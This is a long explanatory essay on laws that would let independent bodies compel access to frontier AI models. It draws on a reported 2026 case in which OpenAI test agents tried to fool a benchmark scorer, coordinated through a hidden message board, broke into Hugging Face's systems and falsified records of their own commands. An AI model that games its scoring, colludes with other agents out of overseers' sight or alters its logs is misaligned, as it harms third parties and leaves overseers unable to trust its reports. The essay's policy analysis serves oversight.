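# Independent bodies with legal power to compel access to AI systems

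## What it means to compel access to an AI system

Compelled access to an AI system is access that the law requires a developer to give, with a penalty or a court order if it refuses. The debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual examples, and statutes identify such companies by computing power, revenue or spending. Outsiders mostly need a developer's permission to examine its models, and the developer chooses whom to admit, agrees the terms and decides how long the access lasts. Proposals to change this would give a body independent of the developers a right of access to the models, to data and documents about them, or to the staff who build them. The proposals differ a good deal over who should hold that right and what the holder could do with it.

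### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using software. These agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

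These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they reported gaps in their data. The agreement limited them to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how extensive the break-in was or how good the planned fixes were. It also did not cover anything before June 26 or after July 13,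 although OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued past July 13.

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because after the incident it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to research. This lack of access is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI gave outsiders less access than insiders had. A legal right to query models would have been of little use in this case without a power to make OpenAI reactivate the model.

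OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report before publication, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private version quoted more than a hundred raw passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR states that, except where the text notes it, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they have some reason to trust it, since METR took no payment and wrote at length about the weaknesses of its own analysis. In a footnote, the investigators are unusually frank about a drawback of working by permission. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

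*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the sole external investigation of the breach. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. However, those advisers worked for OpenAI, while METR and Redwood published under their own names.

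### The parts of an access power

On August 20, while the investigators and OpenAI were still exchanging drafts of the METR report, the State of Alabama subpoenaed the company over the same events. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), a formal order to produce documents, made sixteen requests and gave OpenAI until September 14 to meet them. OpenAI had to preserve anything relevant, list each document it withheld on grounds of legal privilege, and supply a sworn statement that its search was complete. Comparing the invitation with the order shows the choices lawmakers have to make in any law on access.

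One difference is who may make the demand. METR could only ask for access, while Alabama and several authorities that followed could order it. California's attorney general reportedly served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), as did Delaware's Department of Justice (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, reportedly subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer sixteen questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*), though a legislator's questions are not binding unless a committee backs them with a subpoena. American officials can thus already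 compel a good deal, but none of these offices exists to oversee AI, and each has to fit its demand to a law written for something else.

A law must also specify who is subject to the holder's demands. Alabama defined "OpenAI" to include its foundation, subsidiaries, officers and agents. Others can also have evidence, such as a cloud provider, a customer or an evaluator. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation extends to METR, an evaluator. If evaluators can face demands of their own, a developer has to consider that before sharing confidential information with them.

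The two inquiries were nearly opposite in what they covered. METR received detailed records of agents' behavior but had no mandate to judge the company. Alabama's Attorney General asked about the company: its safety measures for the test, its oversight policies, similar incidents, and the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The subpoena also covers all materials relating to the prototype model, but it does not include a demand to run the model.

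A law could open access before a model's release, while the developer is using the model internally, or after an incident, and the timing affects which cases it covers. A right that began only when a company prepared a release would not have applied in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given access during internal use voluntarily, letting METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Access after an incident depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53, California's statute on frontier developers, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition depends on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. A multi-day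 break-in at another company did not meet that definition, because it began inside an evaluation and injured nobody.

The purpose of a power to compel access limits its use. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the investigation aims to find out whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. An investigator could settle that without learning why hundreds of agents chose to cooperate, which is what an engineer would most want to know.

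Access arrangements also differ in who may read the results. The public can read METR's findings, except for what OpenAI redacted. Alabama's documents go to the attorney general's office, and the subpoena makes no provision for publishing them. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted outsiders to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", through legislation if companies would not offer it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal body that investigates air crashes and publishes its own findings.

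Finally, legal power matters when a company refuses a request. On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI preferred to proceed with the data they already had, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. METR's only remedy was to describe the gap in its report. This worked because OpenAI cared how the report would read, and it later collected a fuller set and invited the researchers back. By contrast, when a company ignores a subpoena, the authority can ask a court to order compliance, and the court can punish the company if it disobeys.

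### Kinds of access

"Access" often means access to the model alone, which comes in degrees. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of layers, producing intermediate results called activations. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern each step. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software picks one. With black-box access, an overseer can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as seeing the output probabilities. Goyal and colleagues order these levels from the output inward, layer by layer, and find that how deep an auditor's access needs to go depends on the task.

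A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, is hard to place in this scheme. The model produces this text, so it looks like output, but developers commonly withhold the raw version from customers. METR based its account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face almost entirely on their chains of thought.

An overseer may need several things besides the model, and the Hugging Face investigators had plenty of some but lacked others entirely.

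| Kind of access | What it offers an overseer | What the Hugging Face investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Direct tests of behavior; with white-box access, a view of the internal workings | No use of the main model; use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part |
| Training data and methods | Clues to where a behavior came from | Outside the agreed scope |
| Logs | A record of what the model did in actual use | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
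| Internal documents | What the company knew, planned and decided | Safeguards, the company's own inquiry and its planned fixes all out of scope |
| Staff | Explanations, and pointers to evidence an outsider would not know to ask for | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Computing power | The capacity to run tests and analyze large records | Free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 |

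The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They started with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected, and soon received about 200 more. To find out how much they were missing, they took random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of three of the fifteen messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had accessed the message board, and the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in that set. METR discovered only on that visit that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands. If a statute granted access to "relevant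 logs" but let the developer select them, investigators could easily receive only the first 80 transcripts.

Investigators need computing power to analyze records that run to many millions of words each. The three researchers could not read that much themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised the speed limit on their use from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute over the three visits. OpenAI also had to lift filters against hacking content that were interfering with the analysis. The researchers therefore relied on the developer's own model, which had made up about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and METR concedes that it cannot rule out that the model misled them. A public body with a budget could buy computing power elsewhere, but that would help only if it were allowed to take the records off the developer's premises.

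Access to staff raises a separate difficulty because employees may risk their jobs by talking. Duball relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it is unclear from the published facts who was right. Other employees will have noticed the firings, so a right to interview staff would be more useful if it also protected those who answer.

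### Testing, checking and arguing

Three different jobs are called oversight, and each requires different access. One is testing a model, which means finding out directly what it does, by running it or by studying records of its runs. A tester needs the model or its logs, computing power and technical skill. METR did this kind of work at OpenAI, although it had to rely on records alone.

Checking a company's claims means finding out whether something the developer has said is true, for instance that a safeguard works or that an incident ended on a certain date. This requires documents, logs and answers from staff, preferably under oath, and can sometimes be done without using the model. Under the METR agreement, confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident was outside the investigators' scope, and they did not see that report before publication. Because the two reports appeared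 on the same day, readers might well have assumed that the investigators had verified OpenAI's account.

Arguing the public's case means taking evidence to someone with authority to decide, such as a regulator or a court, and pressing for a particular outcome. An advocate needs evidence too, but also a right to be heard and a pending decision to argue over. The nearest thing to this after the breach was a letter that a coalition of states sent to OpenAI in August. According to the Alabama Attorney General, the states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. An advocate would put that sort of demand to a regulator with the power to halt tests, whereas the states put it to the company itself.

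The three jobs draw on the same facts but require different conduct, which makes it harder for one body to do them all. A tester benefits from good relations with the people who run the systems, and METR says its work depends on such relationships. An advocate who softened a brief to keep being invited back would be failing at the job. A checker needs enough distance from the company to report that a claim is false. Whom an overseer answers to is a separate problem.

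### Five positions

There are five main proposals, and a legislature could combine some of them. The first is a public inspectorate, a government body with its own technical staff and a legal right to test models, demand records and question employees. The second is a statutory advocate, modeled on the consumer advocates who represent customers against electricity and gas companies, with a right to join regulatory cases about AI, obtain evidence from developers and argue for the public. Under the third, a public authority would approve independent researchers and require companies to give them non-public data, as Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the fourth, the government would license independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess how well a developer manages catastrophic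 risk. The fifth is voluntary access, in which developers choose their evaluators and agree terms with them. Its supporters argue that a company will show outsiders more, and sooner, if it cooperates willingly than if it answers through its lawyers.

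## The case for a public inspectorate

A public inspectorate would use state authority to demand access, and its own staff would examine what developers handed over. Governments already oversee nuclear plants, aircraft designs and medical products in roughly this way. The argument for doing the same with frontier models is that a state body can compel access, keep secrets and act on what it finds, and that it answers to a legislature. Other overseers may have one or two of these advantages but rarely have all four.

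### What voluntary access leaves out

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists and tests the most advanced AI models for the state, often before release, but it has no legal right to see any of them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work invaluable. But it warns that, while cooperation stays voluntary, nobody can be sure that the institute will see a new model before its release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when the state and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

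Access before release became a practical problem in 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that keeping AISI's access had taken weeks of work with the developers and the US government, including talks at a gathering of AI companies at a Scottish country house and at the United Nations in New York. By October, AISI had resumed its tests, on models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

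This episode only partly supports the case for compulsion. It shows that voluntary access can stop for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, but the obstacle was another government. A British statute would have left American developers with conflicting orders from the British and American governments, and they would probably have obeyed the American one. A power to compel is most useful to the country where the developer is based, or to a country whose market is too valuable for the developer to leave.

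The power to compel access also matters after something goes wrong. Narayan said that when AI agents cause a serious incident, government must be able to establish quickly what happened. The evidence will usually be on the developer's servers, so a response team without a right to it would have to wait for the company's account, and the company may not have one. Muncaster quotes Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, who points out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. A power that begins only when a developer reports an incident does not cover incidents the developer has not noticed, which is a reason to let inspectors check logs routinely.

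Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give the argument for independent access a mathematical form. Their model has a vendor that sells an AI system and a customer that builds the system into its work, after which switching to another vendor is expensive. The vendor decides how much to spend on reducing harm and how easy to make the system to check. A regulator can penalize the vendor only when there is evidence, and the vendor controls much of it. In these conditions the vendor does whatever visible paperwork it needs to make the sale and no more. Its best level of effort at reducing harm, *e*, is

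*e* = (*P* / *k*) × (*H* + *Δ*)

up to the point where no harm is left to prevent. Here *P* is the size of the penalty and *k* the cost of the safety work. *H* is the vendor's exposure to enforcement through evidence that it or its customer produces, and *Δ* is the exposure that independent audits add.

In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With expensive switching and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it to 0.37. Cheaper switching makes customers more watchful and lowers the probability to 0.27. Adding a strong audit right to cheaper switching lowers it to zero. This last reduction is mostly due to the audit, because by the same equation a *Δ* of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm however expensive switching was.

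The penalty multiplies everything else in the formula, so in the model an inspector with excellent access would change nothing if no sanction could follow. Real companies can respond without a sanction, as OpenAI did when it gave METR more data after the investigators told it about the gaps. But the formula explains why supporters of an inspectorate want access and sanctions in the same law. Burnat and Davidson chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than measuring them, and they assume that the vendor cannot weaken the independent audit. The model also covers only harm that occurs after a customer has adopted the system, so it leaves out accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

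### Secrets, sanctions and accountability

Some of the material an overseer needs to see is dangerous. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know what real help would look like, and a good set of test questions and answers is close to a manual. Governments have staff with security clearances, buildings designed for classified work and criminal penalties for leaks. A developer might reasonably refuse to send its model weights to a university, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. It would have a weaker case for refusing a government laboratory that already handles nuclear secrets, although keeping another copy of the weights anywhere adds to the risk of theft.

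A public body can also act on what it learns. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) carried a message from Narayan to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." A minister with the necessary statutory power could have made that an order. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law, and it lists the lack of statutory access to models separately. The two gaps are closely related. A government that can stop a release but cannot examine the model has to rely on the developer's own evidence, while one with only the right to examine may find a serious danger and be unable to stop the release.

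Accountability is perhaps the most distinctive part of the case, because inspections end in judgments as well as facts. Suppose a test shows that a model gives useful help in one of every fifty attempts to plan a cyberattack. Technical experts can measure that rate, but their expertise can't settle whether the public should accept it. The committee holds that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with government, accountable to Parliament. Legislators can summon the head of an inspectorate, cut its budget or change the law, whereas nobody elected METR. The drawback is that an inspectorate also depends on the politicians in office, who may want it to find no problems.

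### How other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine industries where failures have serious consequences. It covers the certification of civil aircraft, the authorization of radio devices, the approval of medical software, audits of public companies' annual reports, the monitoring of risk in financial securities, and audits of large online platforms. The other three cases are cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, in bulk power systems and among government contractors. Nearly all the regimes are American, but the one for online platforms is the European Union's.

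One study of nine auditing regimes splits an audit into three steps, developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and compares who does each. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses only the auditors. Across the nine cases, the state was more involved where information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to check, risks were poorly understood or a failure could badly hurt outsiders. It was also more involved where the industry was concentrated in a few firms.

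Frontier AI scores high on all of these. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security largely to private firms under public supervision. This would let a small inspectorate spend its time on the work that only it can do.

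Stein and colleagues state that they did not measure how effective any regime was or establish causes, so their study does not show that public audits work better. They ranked the industries by rough indicators. They used the length of technical standards and the share still in development to estimate uncertainty about risk, a national risk register to estimate harm to outsiders, and the number of Google News results to estimate public concern. They also assumed, based on theory, that oversight works when the type of auditor suits the conditions. If existing arrangements came about through lobbying or accident, a pattern among them would be a poor guide to designing new ones.

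Aviation is an example of heavy state involvement, but also a warning. The US Federal Aviation Administration had ample legal power, yet it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because the company had the engineers. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Frontier AI has the same shortage of independent engineers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for AI audits, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, though they call this a first approximation. AISI has 100 or more specialists and is one of the larger teams of its kind, but by that estimate it would still be small for an inspectorate covering every frontier developer.

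### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a working design for such a body. The European Commission (2026) describes the Act as the world's first legally binding framework for managing risks from AI systems and models. The Commission, rather than national regulators, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission's strongest powers concern models "with systemic risk", whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

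An inquiry can start with a warning from outside the AI Office. The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can have up to 60 members under rules the Commission adopted in March 2025. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not yet been classified that way. The alert must give facts and reasons. The AI Office does not have to act on an alert, and it can open an inquiry without one.

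Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the EU market) to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

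Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may do this to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the documents obtained under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, without first finding the documents inadequate. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so it does not need every skill in house.

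For either purpose, the Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API alone gives black-box access, or slightly more. The source code that runs a language model is fairly short and reveals little about what the model will do. That depends mostly on the weights, which the article does not mention. "Further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them, though a provider with a great deal to protect would likely dispute this. The article also does not specify who pays for the computing power, which was a large expense in the METR investigation.

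Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". At several points the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using a formal power. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Most cases may well end this way, as many EU competition cases do. The formal powers would then matter mainly by giving providers a reason to make a decent offer.

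Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

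As enacted, the Act applied its duties on general-purpose models from August 2, 2025, but delayed these enforcement powers until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before the first date have until August 2027 to comply. It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to use the Commission's powers. Burnat and Davidson cite research that describes the AI Office and its panel as under-resourced for the amount of evidence they have to assess.

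The Commission's powers have two gaps. Articles 91 to 93 do not let it enter a developer's offices or question its staff, although it can inspect the premises of the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. An internal prototype that its developer never means to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, may therefore be outside the Commission's reach until it has caused harm, and perhaps afterwards too.

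### Britain's cyber security amendment

British ministers came under pressure to legislate in the autumn of 2026. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. On October 12 Narayan told Parliament that the state could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks. He turned to a bill already in the House of Lords, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. He did not propose a general law on frontier models, and ministers have objected to mandatory testing of them.

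The government tabled an amendment on October 19, and descriptions of it differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure that would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. This fits the Cabinet Office's aims, announced a week earlier, of having serious incidents and near misses reported and learning from them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models, with sanctions if they refuse.

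Smith's reading rests on the idea of a critical supplier, meaning one on which an essential service depends. If an energy company or a data center used an AI model, or something built on a model whose weights anyone can download, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. Both accounts may be right. Ministers can have a modest purpose and still take a wide power, leaving the limits to regulations that they write later. That strengthens Smith's complaint that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for debate. An inspectorate is supposed to draw its authority from the legislature, and a power this wide should have had its own bill.

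Even on the broad reading, the amendment would create a lopsided inspectorate. Its reach would depend on who uses a model in Britain. It could cover a developer because a water company had bought a chatbot, but it would not cover a more capable model that nobody in Britain could buy yet. The expertise and the legal power could also sit in different bodies, since AISI has the testers but is not a regulator. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), many British regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, and no single body coordinates them.

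*Guardrails for growth* came out on November 18, a month after the amendment, and still listed "lack of statutory powers for model access" among its ten gaps. That is only weak evidence that the committee thought the amendment too narrow, since the bill had not become law and the regulations did not exist. The committee's recommendations go well beyond a clause in a cyber bill. They include targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, an international convention, and a government strategy explaining how existing and new laws will work together. The committee also acknowledges that national power is limited, since most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

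Smith raises the opposite worry, that developers will respond to inspection by keeping their models out of Britain. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so other laws or ordinary commercial reasons must have caused the British delays, not compelled access. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is more relevant, but the AI Act is only one of many differences between the two markets. The numbers do support Smith's point about bargaining power. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and needs foreign models, including for its cyber defenses, so it would hesitate to fine a company that could leave.

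### American proposals

The United States would not have that problem, as most of the leading developers are American. New York State has moved partway toward a public inspectorate. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Hochul's announcement, the office will assess large developers and report every year. It could do both from the developers' own filings, without running a model. The Act carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general enforces it, so the office will have to persuade the attorney general to act on any problem it learns about.

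The closest thing to a federal inspectorate is a program proposed in a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 as S. 2938, would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give the department whatever it needed for the program on request, including the underlying code, training data, weights, and details of the architecture and training. The bill explicitly requires white-box access, while Article 92 of the EU AI Act is ambiguous about whether it does.

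The program would run standardized and classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards with the methods a capable adversary would use. It would assess the likelihood of outcomes such as a loss of control or an attack on critical infrastructure. No developer could deploy a covered system without complying, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. The EU sets only maximum fines. Still, a company with billions in revenue might accept paying $1 million a day to release a profitable model early, and would probably worry more about the ban on deployment.

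The computing threshold is a weaker part of the bill. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold next year may be more dangerous than one above it today. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but the EU's arrangement is quicker because its scientific panel can flag individual models for the Commission to classify.

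The senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. In the House, a broader measure, the Frontier Act, already had sponsors from both parties, but Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. President Trump dismissed the urgency of federal rules. The senators' bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

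## The case for a statutory advocate, as in utility regulation

A statutory advocate would argue for the public and leave the judging to a regulator or a court, whereas a public inspectorate would examine developers and judge what it found. More than 40 American states have an office that represents the customers of electricity and gas companies in this way. Nobody appears to have published a plan for an AI advocate, so any account of how one would work has to start from the utility offices and adapt them.

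### Why states created consumer advocates

A state usually lets one electricity company serve each area, because a second set of poles and wires would be wasteful. In return, a public utilities commission controls the company's prices, or rates. A company that wants to charge more files an application and goes through a procedure like a trial, in which its witnesses answer questions under oath and the commissioners decide what rates are "just and reasonable". Katz and Schneider (2020) explain in *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate* that for most of the twentieth century the companies brought lawyers and experts to these cases, and nobody had the job of challenging them. Legislatures began to create consumer advocates in the 1970s, when fuel prices and the cost of nuclear plants pushed rates up sharply. By 1980 electricity companies were requesting about $11 billion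 in increases, more than ten times as much as in 1970.

Customers rarely answered for themselves because no single customer had enough at stake. In November 2025 Florida's commission allowed Florida Power & Light (FPL) to collect an extra $6.9 billion over four years, according to Ritchie (2025), in *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement*. That averages about $1,150 for each of FPL's roughly six million accounts, and most households would pay less because large businesses use far more power. No household would hire an economist and a lawyer to save part of $1,150, while FPL, with the whole $6.9 billion at stake, could afford as many as it needed. Even a customer with the time and training to take part could not claim to represent the others.

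The need for a separate office isn't obvious, because the commission is itself supposed to protect customers. Katz and Schneider, who used to run the advocates' offices in Connecticut and Maine, concede that many commission staff do look out for customers, and that commissions often have much more money than advocates. But they argue that a commission has to balance the interests of customers and utilities, which it can do properly only if both sides have put their case, while an advocate has no such duty. In 2013, Connecticut's governor wanted to auction more than 800,000 household electricity accounts to other suppliers, which might have raised $100 million for a state budget in severe deficit. Katz publicly opposed the plan because she thought it would harm customers, to whom she owed her statutory duty.

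### Forms and powers

According to Katz and Schneider, American advocates share a legal duty to represent consumers, separation from the commission, and a right to take part in its cases and appeal its decisions. RMI's *Public Advocate* (2025), a guide from an energy research group, notes that most of these offices have a statutory right to intervene, or join as a party, in every case before their commission, which other groups lack. Only Alaska and Mississippi deny their advocates the right to appeal. Pennsylvania's advocate appealed in a dispute over whether utilities could charge customers for construction costs. The state's supreme court reversed the commission, and the advocate successfully defended the result at the US Supreme Court in 1989.

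The most common form of advocate is an independent state agency. Katz and Schneider cite a 2004 count of 27. Ohio created its Consumers' Counsel in 1976. A nine-member board chooses its head, and a fee on the utilities funds the office. In 15 states, including Massachusetts, the attorney general's department represents utility consumers, often while also enforcing general consumer law. Three states relied on a citizens' utility board, a non-profit funded by members' dues, donations and grants. Wisconsin's legislature created one in 1979 that later became a private organization, and since 2021 the state's commission has been able to grant it up to $900,000 a year from the utilities.

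A state can also pay for the work without creating an office. AARP's *Consumer Advocate Offices* lists "intervenor compensation" among the ways non-profit groups fund themselves. In California, the commission can order a utility to pay the reasonable costs of a group that made a substantial contribution to its decision, and the utility recovers the money through its rates. The group has to wait until the case is over to be paid, so it needs savings to take part, and it may get nothing if the commission thinks it added little.

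California also has a government advocate, the Public Advocates Office, with an unusually direct power to obtain information. Section 309.5 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, allows the office to compel "the production or disclosure of any information it deems necessary" for its work from any entity the commission regulates. The words "it deems" leave the office, not the company, to judge what is necessary. If a company objects, the commissioner assigned to the case must rule in writing. If no commissioner is assigned, the commission's president must do so.

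The governor appoints the office's director and the state senate confirms the appointment, but the office is part of the commission. Section 309.5 therefore requires rules to stop anyone who argues a case for the office from also advising the commissioners who decide it. The office must meet informally with a company and try in good faith to reach agreement before filing a misconduct complaint against it.

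Some limits on the advocate's power are constitutional, as a California Court of Appeal (2023) ruling for the gas utility SoCalGas showed, and others come from the wording of the statute. The California Public Utilities Commission describes a 2023 dispute in which a firm called Resource Innovations refused a request from the advocate's office, arguing that the commission did not regulate it and that the information did not concern any open case. The office sent the request twice more and met the firm, then had to ask the commission to compel an answer.

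### A rate case in Florida

Florida Power & Light (FPL) applied on February 28, 2025 for higher rates from 2026 to 2029. Florida's advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, intervened, as did consumer and environmental groups, Walmart, several electric-car charging companies, and federal agencies that buy power from FPL. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Order No. PSC-2026-0117-FOF-EI* (2026) describes most of what followed.

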